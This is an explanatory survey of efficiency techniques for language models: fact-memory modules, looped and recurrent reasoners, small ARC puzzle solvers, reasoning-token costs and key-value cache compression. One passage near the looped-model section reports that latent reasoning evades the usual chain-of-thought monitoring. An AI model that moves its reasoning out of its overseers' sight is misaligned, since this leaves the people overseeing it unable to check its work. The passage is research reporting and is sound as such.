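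Wei and colleagues report that a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory averaged 37.34 on 17 tests. Pythia-12B scored 37.24, so the pair did as well with 39% fewer parameters. But the memory was a trained Pythia-6.9B that was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the pair took nearly 20% more computation to train than Pythia-12B, not counting the enormous search. Pythia-6.9B alone scored 36.30, so it already had most of the pair's ability before it was retrained as a memory.

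The way the gains change with the main model's size supports this reading. The table shows average scores for four main models, each alone and with the same 6.9-billion-parameter memory.

| Main model | Alone | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 29.86 | 37.34 | 7.48 |
| 1.4 billion | 32.76 | 37.32 | 4.56 |
| 2.8 billion | 33.89 | 37.56 | 3.67 |
| 6.9 billion | 36.30 | 37.79 | 1.49 |

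Once the memory is attached, making the main model 17 times larger adds less than half a point. We would expect the main model's size to matter more if it did the reasoning and the memory only supplied facts. Instead, the memory, which is larger than the small main model, seems to account for most of the performance. The researchers tuned the weights in the average separately for each test, and for some factual tests the best setting gave the main model no weight. On LogiQA, a logic test, two of the three settings they report gave the memory no weight. But this is weak evidence about reasoning, because all the models scored about 22% on LogiQA, below the 25% expected from guessing.

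The unusual training target seems to help with recall. On biology tasks, Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 with a partner trained in the ordinary way on biology texts, and 23.2 with a memory of the same size trained on the same texts with the unusual target. Training the two partners took the same amount of computation, apart from the search. In another test, the memory completed a hidden four-word phrase from its training text 57% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. Released models probably have room for facts they never learned properly, and better training targets could fill some of it without adding parameters.

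### What moves and what stays

None of these designs reduces the number of bits needed to store an independent fact. A birthday that takes 15 bits in an expert also takes 15 bits in a table or on a disk. However, Engram and Apple's design can change how many of the stored weights have to be in fast memory and take part in the arithmetic for each token.

Apple's smallest model shows how much difference this makes. The table assumes 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and uses the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter. The last column gives the score on tests of specific knowledge.

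| Model | Training tokens | FLOP per token | Fast memory | Slower storage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 million | 1.1 trillion | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 0.32 GB | None | 34.1% |
| 160 million with fetched memory | 2.2 trillion | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 0.36 GB | 9.2 GB | 40.3% |
| Ordinary, 410 million | 2.2 trillion | 8.2 × 10⁸ | 0.82 GB | None | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 2.8 GB | None | 49.7% |

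The model with fetched memory nearly matches the 410-million-parameter model while using less than half as much fast memory and computation. This helps on a phone, which has much more flash storage than working memory. But in total, it takes up almost 12 times as much space as the 410-million-parameter model. The ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model stores far more useful knowledge in less than a third of the space used by the model with fetched memory.

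The bank is a poor way to save storage. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 9 billion bits, over ten times as much as the 410-million-parameter model, yet the model with the bank scores about the same. The bank is probably far from full. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens from a collection of 4.3 trillion, so a fact that appears on only one page had about a one in four chance of being included. The model with the bank can also use only 0.4% of it at once, which could be a problem for questions that combine distant subjects.

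Fetching from the bank adds little time. Pouransari and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version on an Nvidia H100 and measured 1,070 milliseconds for a 40-token answer with the bank in the computer's ordinary memory, compared with 1,017 without a bank.

Engram is even easier to move off the chip. The router in a mixture-of-experts model can't choose experts until the earlier layers have finished. The rows Engram needs depend only on the text, so the software can fetch them while the first layer is still running. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and attached it to a model with 8 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the table would occupy 200 gigabytes, more than twice what the Nvidia chip they used can hold. The model produced tokens only 2.8% more slowly. The experiment didn't test whether such a large table would be worth training, though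 in smaller models the loss kept falling as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues' memory doesn't save computation in this way, because all 6.9 billion of its parameters run on every token. It can run at the same time as the main model, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

This also helps explain Li's finding that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters. A weight that is unused on nearly every token can still store a fact, and a lookup table can also keep such weights out of expensive memory.

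In 2025 Google released Gemma 3n, a model that Cheng and colleagues list as related to Engram. It has large tables that add capacity to its layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any released in 2026 has this kind of memory.

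## Can models reason with less computation?

Moving facts into cheaper memory doesn't reduce the computation needed for reasoning. A model that works through a hard problem still runs all its active parameters once for every token it writes. Researchers are trying to reduce this computation by training models to write less, running the same layers several times before each token, and building small networks that solve puzzles without writing out any steps. Reusing layers saves memory but usually not computation. The small networks need very little computation, but most of them can solve only the kind of puzzle they were trained on.

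### What a chain of thought costs

Leading models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. By the rule of thumb, a 100-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, takes 100 × 2 × 49 billion, or 9.8 × 10¹², FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, those take a hundred times as much computation, or 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, the user also waits 200 seconds for the reasoning. Extra chips shorten this wait only a little, because each token depends on the ones before it.

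Writing out intermediate results helps because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row before it outputs a token. Once a result is in the text, the model can start again from the first layer and build on it. But a token from V4-Pro's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer produces thousands of numbers, and only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. The model also runs the whole network to produce words like "therefore," which add little to the argument.

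### Training models to write less

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not favor shorter reasoning. Developers can change this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token the model generates.

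The size of the penalty can determine whether training favors long or short chains. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it writes 8,000 tokens and 70% when it writes 2,000, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, long chains earn 0.74 on average and short ones 0.66, so training favors long chains. With a penalty of 0.05, long chains earn 0.50 and short ones 0.60, so training favors short chains, and the share of problems solved falls from 90% to 70%.

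In this example, short chains use about 2,900 tokens per solved problem and long ones about 8,900. But each additional problem that long chains solve takes 30,000 extra tokens, because the model writes 6,000 more tokens on every problem to solve another 20% of them. Ideally, a model would write at length only on problems that need it, but it can't always identify them before it starts.

A model can also shorten its chain of reasoning by replacing ordinary words with special symbols. Abstract-CoT, a 2026 method, gives the model a reserved vocabulary, whose meanings it learns in training, and has it reason in a short sequence of these symbols. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) says the method uses up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and approaches the performance of written reasoning. In that best case, the 10,000 tokens in the earlier example would shrink to about 860.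 Computation would fall by the same factor, since each symbol still takes one full run of the network.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model does more computation before each token instead of writing more tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Ouro, the best-known family of these models. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. The numbers that represent each token pass through all 24 layers, and the result goes back into the first layer. After four passes, the model outputs a token. It has done as much computation as a 96-layer network but stores only 24 layers.

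The weights therefore take up a quarter of the memory of 96 separate layers, while the computation is the same. The table compares Ouro with two ordinary models from the Qwen3 family. Zhu and colleagues measured all the scores on models that hadn't been fine-tuned for chat. The memory column assumes 16 bits per weight, and the FLOP column multiplies the usual rule by the number of passes. That multiplication slightly overstates Ouro's computation, because its vocabulary table isn't part of the loop.

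| Model | Passes | Memory for weights | FLOP per token | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 2.8 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 67.4 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 8 GB | 8.0 × 10⁹ | 73.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 4 | 5.2 GB | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 74.6 | 80.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 GB | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 76.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 |

Ouro roughly matches models about three times its size on reasoning tests, but uses 30% to 40% more computation per token than they do. Its smaller size justifies the extra computation on a phone, where memory is scarce, but not for a company whose main expense is computation. Ouro also hasn't replaced the chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues trained "Thinking" versions that loop and write out their reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the larger one scored 50.3%, compared with 66.7% for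 Qwen3-8B.

Ouro may have taken less computation to train. It was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. When all the passes are counted, training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much as training Qwen3-4B. However, the developers used different training text, and Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked questions, which probably explains part of its lead on MATH500.

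### What the extra passes add

Zhu and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which every model trained on the same text. In one, they repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, whether they used their layers once or looped through them four times.

Looping made a large difference on a task called Mano, which needs very few facts but many steps. The model reads an arithmetic expression and must output the remainder after dividing the result by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. For (7 × 5) + 4, the result is 39 and the answer is 16. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a transformer with 3 layers got 11.0% right. Looping those layers four times raised this to 92.2%, while a transformer with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation, got 34.8%.

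In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of a transformer's record of every token.

| Network | Stored layers | Passes | Layers of computation | Accuracy, up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0% |
| Transformer | 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2% |
| Transformer | 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8% |
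| Mamba | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Mamba | 4 | 6 | 24 | 99.4% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1 | 24 | 37.5% |

A looped network can learn a procedure once and apply it at every pass, while a deep network without loops has to learn it separately in each group of layers that uses it. Zhu and colleagues think this is why networks without loops need more examples. Looping also let their models learn to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" from fewer examples. But the benefit depends on reusing a small number of layers many times. A transformer with 6 layers and two passes did no better on the hardest Mano problems than the one with 12 separate layers.

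In theory, loops could also shorten some reasoning. Zhu and colleagues proved this for the problem of deciding whether a series of links connects one item to another. In each pass, a simplified looped network can join pairs of connections it has already found, which doubles the number of links it can span. A thousand links would then take about ten passes instead of a thousand steps. But the network in the proof must get wider as the number of items grows, so fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean less arithmetic.

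On ordinary text, looping helps much less. Yu and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens and measured their perplexity, a version of the loss that roughly corresponds to how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A Mamba network with 6 layers had a perplexity of 21.96 with one pass and 19.98 with four. A network with 24 separate layers, which uses the same amount of computation as four passes through 6 layers, reached 16.15. Looping therefore lowered perplexity by only a third as much as adding layers did. The transformers they tested gave almost the same result.

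This fits the storage experiments, since much ordinary text depends on names, phrases and facts. Yu and colleagues also report that looped models remain competitive on seven tests of common sense and reasoning, but the models in that comparison were too weak for the result to mean much. On PIQA, where each question has two options, they all scored between 50% and 53%.

### How many passes does a token need?

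Looped models might save computation as well as memory if easy tokens could leave the loop early. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded which token each of eight looped models, including four versions of Ouro, ranked highest after every pass. In six of the eight, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first pass.

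Yet Ouro's smaller Thinking model solved only 0.3% of the 2025 AIME problems with one pass, compared with 46.3% with four. Both findings can be true because a solution runs to thousands of tokens, most of which follow easily from the text before them. If the first pass would choose differently for 11% of tokens, that is 110 in every thousand, and one wrong number can ruin the rest of the solution.

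A model that used four passes for a fifth of its tokens and one for the rest would average 1.6 passes. Current models don't come close to this. In Ouro, a small component called an exit gate estimates after each pass whether to stop. After the gate was trained further, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with 67% with all four. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and found that the gate typically signaled a stop more than three passes after the predicted token had stopped changing.

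They also found little sign that looped models do more work on harder problems. The number of times a model changed its preferred token differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. Extra passes can even do harm. Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro with eight passes, but training became unstable, so they reduced the number to four. When they ran the finished models with more than four passes, scores fell. The larger Thinking model scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME with four passes and 39.0% with eight.

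Stopping early also causes a problem in Mamba. Each pass updates its own running summary, so if a token skips the later passes, their summaries never include it. When Yu and colleagues let a model skip passes in this way, its perplexity rose from about 12 to as much as 600. After they trained it further with passes missing, it used about half the passes, and its perplexity stayed within 3% to 4% of the full model's.

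The saving in time was smaller because tokens leave the loop at different points and chips work best on regular batches. Skipping gave no speedup on a single text, but the larger model ran up to 1.83 times as fast on 64 texts at once. Yu and colleagues measured only how quickly the model reads text, while a chain of thought is slow because the model has to write it.

Looping also enlarges the key-value cache, the working memory in which a transformer keeps data about every token it has read or written. Ouro's four passes create four sets of data. The model needs all four sets while reading the prompt, but while writing it can discard all but the last pass's set, with almost no loss on grade-school math problems and a two-point loss on MATH500.

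When a model doesn't put its reasoning into words, people have less to read, and Olszowiec and colleagues note that the usual monitoring of chains of thought misses it. Researchers can decode a looped model's preferred token after each pass, but a series of tokens explains much less than a written argument.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

The most dramatic claims that models can reason with little computation are based on results from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, so they suit small networks.

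Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, divided between a module that updates often and one that updates slowly, and it revises its answer repeatedly without writing any text. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one set of weights in place of the two modules and has only 7 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this kind of repeated correction on each puzzle the defining theme of 2025, and reports that networks with 7 million parameters had become competitive without pretraining.

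Engdahl and colleagues, drawing on an analysis of HRM by ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, explain that both networks train on the example pairs of the puzzles they will later have to solve. The developers make many altered copies of each puzzle, for instance by rotating it or swapping its colors. The network learns a separate set of numbers for each copy, and a vote among its answers to the copies decides the final one. A new puzzle therefore requires more training before the network can attempt it. This helps explain why such small networks cost $1.48 (HRM) and $1.76 (TRM) a puzzle.

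Their small size also depends partly on which parameters are counted. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde, a developer who publishes only under that name, estimates that TRM trains more than 300 million parameters if we include the learned numbers for each puzzle. mvakde trained an ordinary four-layer transformer with 28 million parameters on the same kind of data. It solved 27.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $2, including training. TRM solves about 40%, but a network doesn't need recurrence to get a substantial score cheaply. The result is self-reported, and mvakde isn't sure why the method works. One possible reason is that the network learned to predict the question grids as well as the answers.

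ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores of 2.0% for HRM and 7.8% for TRM on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The scores are listed for different sets of puzzles, so they don't reliably show which network is better, but both are low.

### BDH-CQ and the cost of a puzzle

BDH-CQ, which Engdahl and colleagues at the company Pathway presented in August 2026, doesn't need to train on each new puzzle. It reads the example pairs one at a time and updates an internal memory while its weights stay fixed. It then reads the new grid, repeatedly revises its internal state using that memory, and outputs an answer. With 150 million parameters, it solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts allowed at each.

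Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 a puzzle, based on a measured time of 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip and an assumed rent of $3 an hour. They also give a cost of $0.0027 for the setting that scored 29.5%, nearly four times as much. Auditors from another project and New York University reproduced the score without access to the weights, but they are co-authors of the paper. Pathway keeps the exact design and training method secret.

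For comparison, the test's organizers report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle. The table shows these systems side by side, but the scores for the two large commercial models come from a different set of puzzles, and the costs don't all cover the same things.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 to $0.0027 | Running only |
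| mvakde's transformer | 27.5% | $0.005 | Training and running |
| TRM | About 40% | $1.76 | Training on the puzzles and running |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | $0.040; about $0.008 after a price cut | Leaderboard cost |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | Leaderboard cost |

BDH-CQ is 60 to 220 times cheaper than Gemini per solved puzzle. But it leaves 70% of the puzzles unsolved, and those are presumably the harder ones. Even if a user could tell exactly which of BDH-CQ's answers were wrong and sent only those puzzles to Gemini, the bill would fall by at most 30%.

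OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low-effort setting, performs more like BDH-CQ. At the price OpenAI has charged for Luna since a cut in July 2026, BDH-CQ costs between 3 and 10 times less per solved puzzle. Luna's price presumably includes some profit, and customers are paying for a model that can also write letters and fix programs.

Engdahl and colleagues trained BDH-CQ only on puzzles like those in the test, and their own experiments suggest that its skills are quite narrow. After being shown examples of two to four colored bars sorted by height, it sorted up to five bars nearly perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In another set of puzzles with three test grids each, it solved only one or two of the three in about a third of cases, though a solver that had found the right rule should usually get all three. They leave language and mathematics to future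 work, so these results don't yet show whether a general model could reason with so little computation.

### Taking the idea to language

Sapient has tried this with HRM. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion unique tokens of text, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,500. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3.5 2B, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, scored 64.5% and 53.0% in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that HRM-Text took 96 to 432 times less computation to train than the open models they compared it with.

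Much of this efficiency comes from how Wang and colleagues trained HRM-Text. They used only questions and instructions paired with answers, and computed the loss only on the answers. They also let the network use the whole question at each position in it, whereas a normal language model uses only the earlier words. They added these changes one at a time, keeping training computation fixed.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
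|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, loss on all text | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Loss on answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| And full view of the question | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| And HRM's recurrent design | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The recurrent design accounts for about 8 of the 20 points gained on MMLU and 9 of the 36 on GSM8K. With the same training computation, the best ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters scored 56.7% on MMLU, four points below HRM-Text. Wang and colleagues also found that HRM's predictions keep changing in its later steps, while those of an ordinary looped transformer settle early. This suggests HRM makes better use of its extra passes.

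The comparison with larger models is less convincing. Those models were trained to predict all kinds of text, while HRM-Text was trained to answer questions, which is what the tests require. Some of its training answers came from existing reasoning models, and the $1,500 doesn't include the cost of building those models. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. Wang and colleagues list 22.4% on MATH for Ouro 1.4B, while Zhu and colleagues report 82.4% on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from the same benchmark.

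HRM-Text also saves much more computation in training than in use. For each token, the fast module runs three times and the slow module once, and the model then repeats the whole sequence. Each module holds half of the network, so this comes to four full passes, or about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. HRM-Text might make up for this by writing less, since Wang and colleagues removed long chains of thought from its training text, but they don't compare the total computation per solved problem.

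They acknowledge that broad factual knowledge still depends on more parameters and more varied text, and suggest pairing a compact reasoner with a separate memory such as Engram. This is close to Karpathy's cognitive core. They have tested the design only up to 1 billion parameters. TRM's simpler version became unstable when they trained it at that size, so designs that work on puzzles may not work in large language models.

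### The price of a solved task

What matters to a user is the average price of a solved task, which is the price per token, times the number of tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs too many tokens per attempt or fails too often.

Prices can also change when the computation doesn't. According to Engdahl and colleagues, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026. If the model kept writing the same number of tokens, the cost per solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell from about 12 cents to 2.3 cents. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the model, or it may have accepted a lower profit. We can't tell which from price records alone. A trend measured over a few months can also depend heavily on whether it includes a cut like this one.

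Over longer periods, the fall in prices on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to explain by profit margins alone. ARC Prize lists a June 2024 entry that cost $40,000 and scored 43% by having a language model write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. Six months later, another entry scored 53.6% for $2,900. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves nearly all the puzzles at $0.52 each, so even 400 puzzles would cost about $208.

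This is one test, though, and its example puzzles have been public since 2019. Researchers have since produced large collections of similar puzzles for training, so some of the fall in price is probably due to practice on this kind of problem. We shouldn't expect the price of every reasoning task to have fallen as fast.

The last few tasks a system can solve are also much more expensive than the average. BDH-CQ's cheapest setting solved 111 of the 400 puzzles at $0.0009 per puzzle attempted, while the standard setting solved 118 at $0.0027. Across all 400 puzzles, the standard setting's extra cost was about 10 cents per additional solution, roughly 30 times the cheapest setting's average cost per solution. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, so the extra computation may not have helped.

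Total spending on reasoning can rise even as each task gets cheaper. Once a puzzle costs a fraction of a cent, users and developers move on to problems that models can barely solve, where each additional success takes many more tokens. In September 2025, an entry on ARC-AGI-2 cost $476 and solved 26% of the puzzles.

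## Can models keep long texts in working memory at lower cost?

A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, or works through a large program, must keep the earlier text available. In an ordinary transformer, the memory this takes grows with the length of the text, and the computation for attention grows with the square of that length. Developers have greatly reduced both. DeepSeek's September 2026 model needs about 1/437 as much of this memory per token as the company's first model did. Some designs use a fixed amount of memory, but they can't recall everything in the text, so developers usually combine them with ordinary attention.

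### Attention and the key-value cache

In each layer, the attention step turns a token's list of numbers into three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. The network uses the query to search the earlier text, compares it with the keys, and takes information from the values. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score.
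2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is the query, kⱼ the key and d the length of each list, so a slightly higher score gets a much larger weight.
3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they never change. Recalculating them for every new token would take far too much computation, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, so the software stores them in the key-value cache, which grows by one entry per token.

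An attention head compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so it makes about n²/2 comparisons to read n tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 128,000 tokens takes about 8.2 billion. The second text is 128 times as long but takes over 16,000 times as many comparisons.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, shows how much memory the cache can take. The model has 80 layers, and each stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, and a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 gigabytes. Four users with texts of that length would need more memory for their caches than the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up.

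In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared this cache with the space Llama 3's weights have for their training text. Seventy billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion training tokens, is about 0.07 bits per token. The cache uses 35 million times as much for each token in the prompt. Karpathy mostly agreed that the comparison matters. He called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of what the model read in training, and compared the cache to working memory. A model can give a roughly correct answer about a book from its weights, but it gives a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

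The figure of 35 million compares storage space, though, and is a poor measure of how much a model learns from each token. A token carries only about 17 bits, while Llama 3 70B uses 2.6 million bits of cache for it. Nearly all of that consists of intermediate results that the network could recalculate from the text, so the cache could be much smaller.

### Storing less for each token

The simplest remedy is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3 70B uses it, with 64 query heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own. The drawback is that heads in the same group have to search the same keys.

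Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, and the network recovers the keys and values for all the heads from that list. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, each layer of this kind in Moonshot's Kimi K3 stores about 1.1 kilobytes per token. A layer of Llama 3 70B stores 4.1 kilobytes. The methods in both models reduce the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

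DeepSeek's V4 models also merge neighboring tokens. Some layers combine every few tokens into one cache entry, using weights learned in training, and others combine much longer stretches. Merging makes it harder to distinguish individual tokens, so each layer also keeps separate entries for the most recent ones. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. The V4 models' caches are about 2% of the size they would be with ordinary grouped-query attention that used eight sets of keys and values, as Llama 3 70B does.

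V4.1-Flash goes further by letting groups of layers share the same entries and storing most of each entry's numbers in 4 bits each. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. That figure excludes the entries for recent tokens, whose number doesn't grow with the text. The table shows how much memory a million tokens would take, although Llama 3 70B can't process texts that long.

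| Model | Growing cache per token | For a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 328 kilobytes | 328 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | About 27 kilobytes on each chip | About 27 gigabytes on each chip |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | About 3.6 kilobytes | About 3.6 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 0.89 kilobytes | 0.89 gigabytes |

V4.1-Flash also uses less compute to read a prompt. The upper half of its layers takes long-range keys and values from the middle layer's output, so most tokens in a prompt can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. This suits AI agents, which usually read far more than they write.

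DeepSeek reports that storing the cache in 4 bits barely reduces accuracy, and that V4.1-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro before fine-tuning. But V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on much more data, which could raise its scores enough to hide some loss from the smaller cache.

Further savings seem possible. Storing the text alone would take only about 2 bytes per token, and V4.1-Flash still stores over 400 times that. But getting close to 2 bytes would mean recalculating everything else, which the cache exists to avoid.

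### Attending to selected tokens

Even with a smaller cache, a network may still compare each token with all the earlier ones. In V3.2, DeepSeek added a way to skip most of these comparisons and otherwise kept the previous model's design. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, called the lightning indexer, that gives every earlier token a rough score using short lists of low-precision numbers. The main attention step then uses only the k tokens with the highest scores.

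If k is 2,000 and the text is a million tokens long, full attention uses a million cache entries to produce the next token, while sparse attention uses 2,000. Once the text is longer than k, the main step takes the same amount of computation per token however long the text gets. The indexer still has to score every token, so *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives its total computation as proportional to the square of the length, though with a much smaller constant.

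On long texts, that small constant eventually matters. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that when a model like V3.2 writes with a long text in memory, the indexer takes up the time, rather than the attention it feeds. Attention can't start until the indexer finishes. The paper proposes letting some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, as V4.1-Flash does.

Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache either, because the model might select any token later. On the server in that study, memory limited the model to six texts of 128,000 tokens at once, or two of 195,000. DeepSeek's newer models therefore combine selection with compression. Their main risk is that the indexer overlooks an important token. That token stays in the cache, though, so the model can still find it when it processes the next token.

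The combined savings in computation are large. When the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation to write each token, if low-precision operations count for less. A model shaped like Chinchilla would need about 18 times as much. Even a perfect replacement for attention could therefore save V4.1-Flash only about 20% of its computation per token at a million tokens.

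### A memory that doesn't grow

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. For each token, the network multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the products to the table. If the key and value each have 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128, or 16,384, entries. An ordinary attention head stores both the key and the value, or 256 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the table after 64 tokens. State-space models such as Mamba work similarly.

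To look something up, the network multiplies the table by a query. The result is the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. If the query matches one key exactly and is at right angles to all the others, the result is that key's value. But in 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. As more tokens arrive, their keys overlap and the network gets back a mixture of values.

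Better rules for updating the table can reduce this problem. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention first looks up what the table already returns for a new key, then adds only the difference between that and the new value. It also lets old entries fade, at a separate rate for each row of the table. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another team, reports that replacing an older rule with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

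No updating rule can remove the limit entirely. A memory with a fixed number of bits has a limited number of states. If there are more possible texts than states, two texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model can't reproduce both. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-size memory limits how well a model can copy text. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size. In their experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models and coped better with longer texts. Pretrained transformers were also far better at retrieving information from a prompt.

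In practice, models can fail long before they reach the theoretical limit. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Moonshot's method, reports tests on small networks with two layers and two heads per layer. One task was to repeat a random sequence backwards. Another was to read pairs such as "A 1, C 3, B 0" and give the number that went with B. The sequences were 256 to 2,048 tokens long. Moonshot's method was the most accurate throughout, while Mamba-2 failed every task.

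Four tables of 16,384 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, could in principle hold about 60,000 random tokens from DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary. So Mamba-2 probably failed because of how it updates its memory, not because it lacked space. It lets old information fade but doesn't correct what is already stored.

A fixed-size memory also has to discard details before it is clear which ones will be needed. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about one clause, the model may already have lost the wording. Putting the question before the contract could help, but the details an agent will need an hour later are often unpredictable.

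### Why hybrids keep some full attention

Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. The full-attention layers can still find an exact name or number anywhere in the text. Kimi Linear, Moonshot's test of this design, has three linear layers for every full one, which cuts the cache by up to 75%. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a model that used full attention in every layer. Both had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. All the tests in the table except MMLU-Pro use long texts.

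| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| RULER (finding and tracking details) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart) | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench V2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining several sources) | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

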